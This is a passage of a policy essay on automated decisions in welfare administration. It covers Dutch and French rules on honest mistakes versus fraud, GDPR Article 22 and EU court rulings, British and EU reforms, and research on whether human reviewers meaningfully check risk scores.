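Dutch politicians have proposed something similar called *vergisrecht*, from the word for making a mistake. It is part of a bill on enforcing social security law, which the lower house passed on 2 July 2026 (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The bill was still before the senate in August, according to the page *Wet handhaving sociale zekerheid* on the legislation tracker BILL. The bill would give agencies more room to issue warnings and treat people individually, and give claimants more protection against having to repay money.

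One speaker in the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, explained how it would work. An agency would first establish whether someone had broken a rule, then ask how far she was to blame, and only then decide whether to impose a penalty. Someone who broke a rule by mistake could therefore avoid a penalty. This would restore the distinction between mistakes and fraud that the inquiry found missing. It seems to leave more to officials' judgment than the French law, under which a first mistake corrected in time brings no penalty unless the person acted in bad faith.

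A second bill would strengthen citizens' safeguards in general administrative law, which could extend protection beyond benefits, but it is further from becoming law. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, interior minister Heerma (2026) announced that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages, to take account of what public bodies can manage.

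### Whether software can recognise good faith

Two people each fail to declare a small pension and each receive €6,000 too much. One forgot about the pension and the other hid it. A program that compares their declarations with the pension fund's records will find the same discrepancy in both cases. Such systems find overpayments, but the Défenseur des droits concludes that no automated system can detect fraud, because fraud requires intent and automated systems cannot detect intent.

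More data would narrow the gap in some cases. A record that a claimant had opened three reminders about declaring pensions would count against her. But records can also mislead. Monsieur H, a retired man who spoke French but couldn't read it, filled in and returned two questionnaires about his income without understanding them, and left out several sources. The omissions look like a repeated lie, and the Défenseur learned the real reason for them by looking into his complaint.

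French officials also use fixed rules that take no account of intent. The national family benefits fund tells its inspectors to suspect fraud whenever a claimant has spent more than 92 days abroad in a year, whether or not she knew about the limit. One local fund suspected it whenever a check of documents found an overpayment of more than €5,000. A person applying such a rule recognises good faith no better than a computer would. A finding of fraud adds 10% to the debt, can let the fund reclaim money from much further back, and removes the claimant's right to ask for the debt to be waived.

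The law can partly avoid the problem by presuming good faith. Software can check whether a mistake is someone's first and whether she corrected it in time, and if so, waive the penalty automatically. Only cases with evidence of dishonesty would need a person's attention, and software could not make accusations itself. But a cheat would also get one attempt without a penalty. If funds catch one false declaration in five and someone who is caught only has to repay the money, she keeps on average €800 of every €1,000 she falsely claims. That loss seems acceptable where cheating is rare. In 2024, French family benefit funds carried out 2.5 million checks and classed 49,000 files as fraud.

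Preventing the mistakes would be better still, and automation can do a good deal to help. Nobody gains from ticking the wrong box, so this is the kind of error critics have in mind at step 4 of the argument about error. Under a recent French reform, claimants no longer have to report information the administration already holds. A year later, 96% of declarations went through without a request for changes, according to the Cnaf, the national family benefits fund. Some people presumably approved wrong figures without checking them, as users of chatbots do, so the 96% doesn't measure accuracy. But there was plenty to improve. Members of the Assemblée nationale heard that uncorrected errors in family benefits paid for 2024 came to €6.8 billion, or 8.5% of the total.

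The fear of making a mistake may also keep people from claiming benefits. In France, an estimated 34% of those entitled to the minimum income and 50% of those entitled to the pension top-up don't claim them. The Défenseur suggests that the stigma of a possible fraud accusation is one reason. Complicated forms and ignorance must be others, and the figures don't separate these causes. Still, someone who would be badly harmed by a mistake on a form may sensibly decide not to fill it in.

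### Article 22 and the right to a human decision

The right to a human decision can protect people's autonomy only indirectly, by giving them a way to influence what others decide about their lives. It doesn't let them make those decisions themselves. When a bank refuses a woman's loan application, the decision isn't hers, whether a manager or a computer made it.

The best-known right to a human decision is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still give her point of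 view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" is a weakness, because an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have had nobody to question, since the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would have denied deciding anything.

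The Défenseur des droits applies the same reasoning to benefit checks. If a risk score largely determines whether officials open an investigation, the scoring may count as the decision even though a person signs the letter. On that reading, Article 22 of the GDPR might have applied to the Dutch model, but the regulation took effect only in May 2018, after most of the damage was done.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the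 outcome. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

Such an explanation helps someone who wants to object. If the customer learns that a change of address lowered her score, she can point out that she moved to look after her mother. Public bodies can be as secretive as companies, however. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) complains that the Cnaf is still defending the secrecy of its current risk-scoring code in a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The group says the fund published a new version of the algorithm on its website only five days before filing that defence. The case was still pending when the Défenseur finished its report that spring.

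### Britain's new rule and the EU's proposal

Britain kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For most automated decisions with significant effects, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions. They must instead tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, get a human to intervene and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so approving a decision without reviewing it shouldn't count as involvement.

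This mostly turns a restriction on automated decisions into a right to complain about them, and the value of that right depends on how many people use it. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants objects, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, 8 of the 100 errors are fixed. Having a person review all 1,000 refusals could correct more errors, but only if the reviewer did more than glance at each one. It would also cost far more and delay everyone's answer.

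The European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would reword the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

Governments resisted at least some of this. The Council of the EU, where they negotiate, circulated a compromise in February 2026. The digital rights network EDRi then examined a draft and, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. By June the negotiations on the package's two halves had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the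 AI rules on 7 May, but the data protection half, which includes Article 22, was still unsettled, so the article's original wording still applied.

### Reasons to want a person to decide

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined four possible grounds for such a right and found that none justifies it in general. The four grounds are that people decide more accurately than machines, that those affected have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that state decisions should be properly reasoned and fitted to the individual, and that machine decisions have harmful side effects on others.

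Accuracy is the weakest of these grounds for a right to a human decision, because machines are often more accurate than people and are improving. The interest in taking part and receiving reasons is more promising, but a machine can sometimes serve it too. For example, a benefits office could let a claimant correct her data and see how the correction affects her result. An official's stated reasons may not be the real ones, so a claimant who meets an official may know no more about why she lost than one who receives a printout.

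Huq therefore prefers a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. A risk score is well calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% turn out to have the problem it predicts. Such a right would be a valuable protection against careless systems, but it wouldn't have saved the Dutch parents from the strict rule. A perfectly calibrated model would have found the families with small mistakes more reliably, and officials would still have reclaimed their whole allowances.

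Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends the right to a human decision on grounds that would hold even if machines improved. She argues that in some cases a machine's decision would be unjust even if human experts agreed that it was correct. When someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for their dignity requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the decision. Susienka bases this on people's shared vulnerability and on a responsibility for one another that she thinks is more fundamental than having someone to blame for errors. A judge who sends a man to prison knows what it is to fear losing her own freedom, and she has to live with her decision.

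This explains why many people would object to a flawless sentencing computer. But the argument applies only to some decisions. It clearly doesn't cover a €10 phone contract, while a childcare allowance is a harder case, since a family that loses one can lose its home. The argument is also weaker in practice than in principle, because many human deciders bear very little of the moral weight of their decisions. An official who approves sixty fraud files in an afternoon, based on recommendations whose reasoning she can't see, hardly makes any of those decisions herself. And a man wrongly kept in prison for three extra months because no judge was available might doubt that waiting for a human decision had respected his dignity.

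In a survey by Kaiser and colleagues, strong majorities in six countries preferred to have a human decide, which shows that Susienka's intuition is widespread. The survey can't show whether people want a person's judgment or only someone they can explain themselves to.

### What human reviewers change

The value of a human decision depends a good deal on whether reviewers ever disagree with the machine. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, 2015). They had little time for each person, feared having to justify a change to their superiors, and tended to see the computer as objective.

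In France, special panels review suspected benefit fraud, and in 2023 they confirmed fraud in 92% of the files they received. The Défenseur des droits takes this as a sign that panels trust the files almost automatically. But staff had already removed many weaker cases, so a careful panel might also have confirmed most of the rest. A low rate of disagreement can result from either good screening or careless review. A better test is whether reviewers disagree more often when the recommendation is wrong.

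A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made that test possible. Call workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and for a time the fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they had no warning of the fault and needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

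Reviewers may also depart from a score because they care about something it leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges in Virginia who received predictions of whether offenders would commit another crime. The judges generally gave higher-risk offenders longer sentences, but they were systematically lenient with the young, who are the most likely to reoffend. This leniency was an error by the score's measure, and it helps explain why the predictions did not clearly reduce reoffending, but it was right according to a long tradition that treats young people as less to blame. It is a public version of the gardener's tomatoes, and a strict duty to follow the score would have prevented it.

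Discretion also has drawbacks. Two people with the same record can get different results because one official is kinder than another, and an official who departs from a score may do so out of prejudice as easily as mercy. The Défenseur des droits worries that rigid instructions stop inspectors in French benefit offices from judging intent properly, but also that too much latitude makes the outcome depend on where a claimant lives.

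A human decider protects a person's autonomy only if that person can be heard and the decider can depart from the score. Humans decided the Dutch parents' cases throughout. But the officials who checked the parents couldn't see the reasons for a score and often wouldn't say what was wrong, so parents had no way to answer. Parents who went to court got a hearing, but for years the judges held that they could not legally reduce a repayment, however small the mistake.

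Both conditions depend on organisations giving reviewers enough time, information and authority. A reviewer needs the claimant's own account as well as the file, enough time to read both, and no reason to fear a superior if she disagrees. It also helps if she is not reviewing her own earlier decision. Members of the French fraud panels may have already helped classify the same file as fraud, and the Défenseur des droits wants the funds to end this practice.
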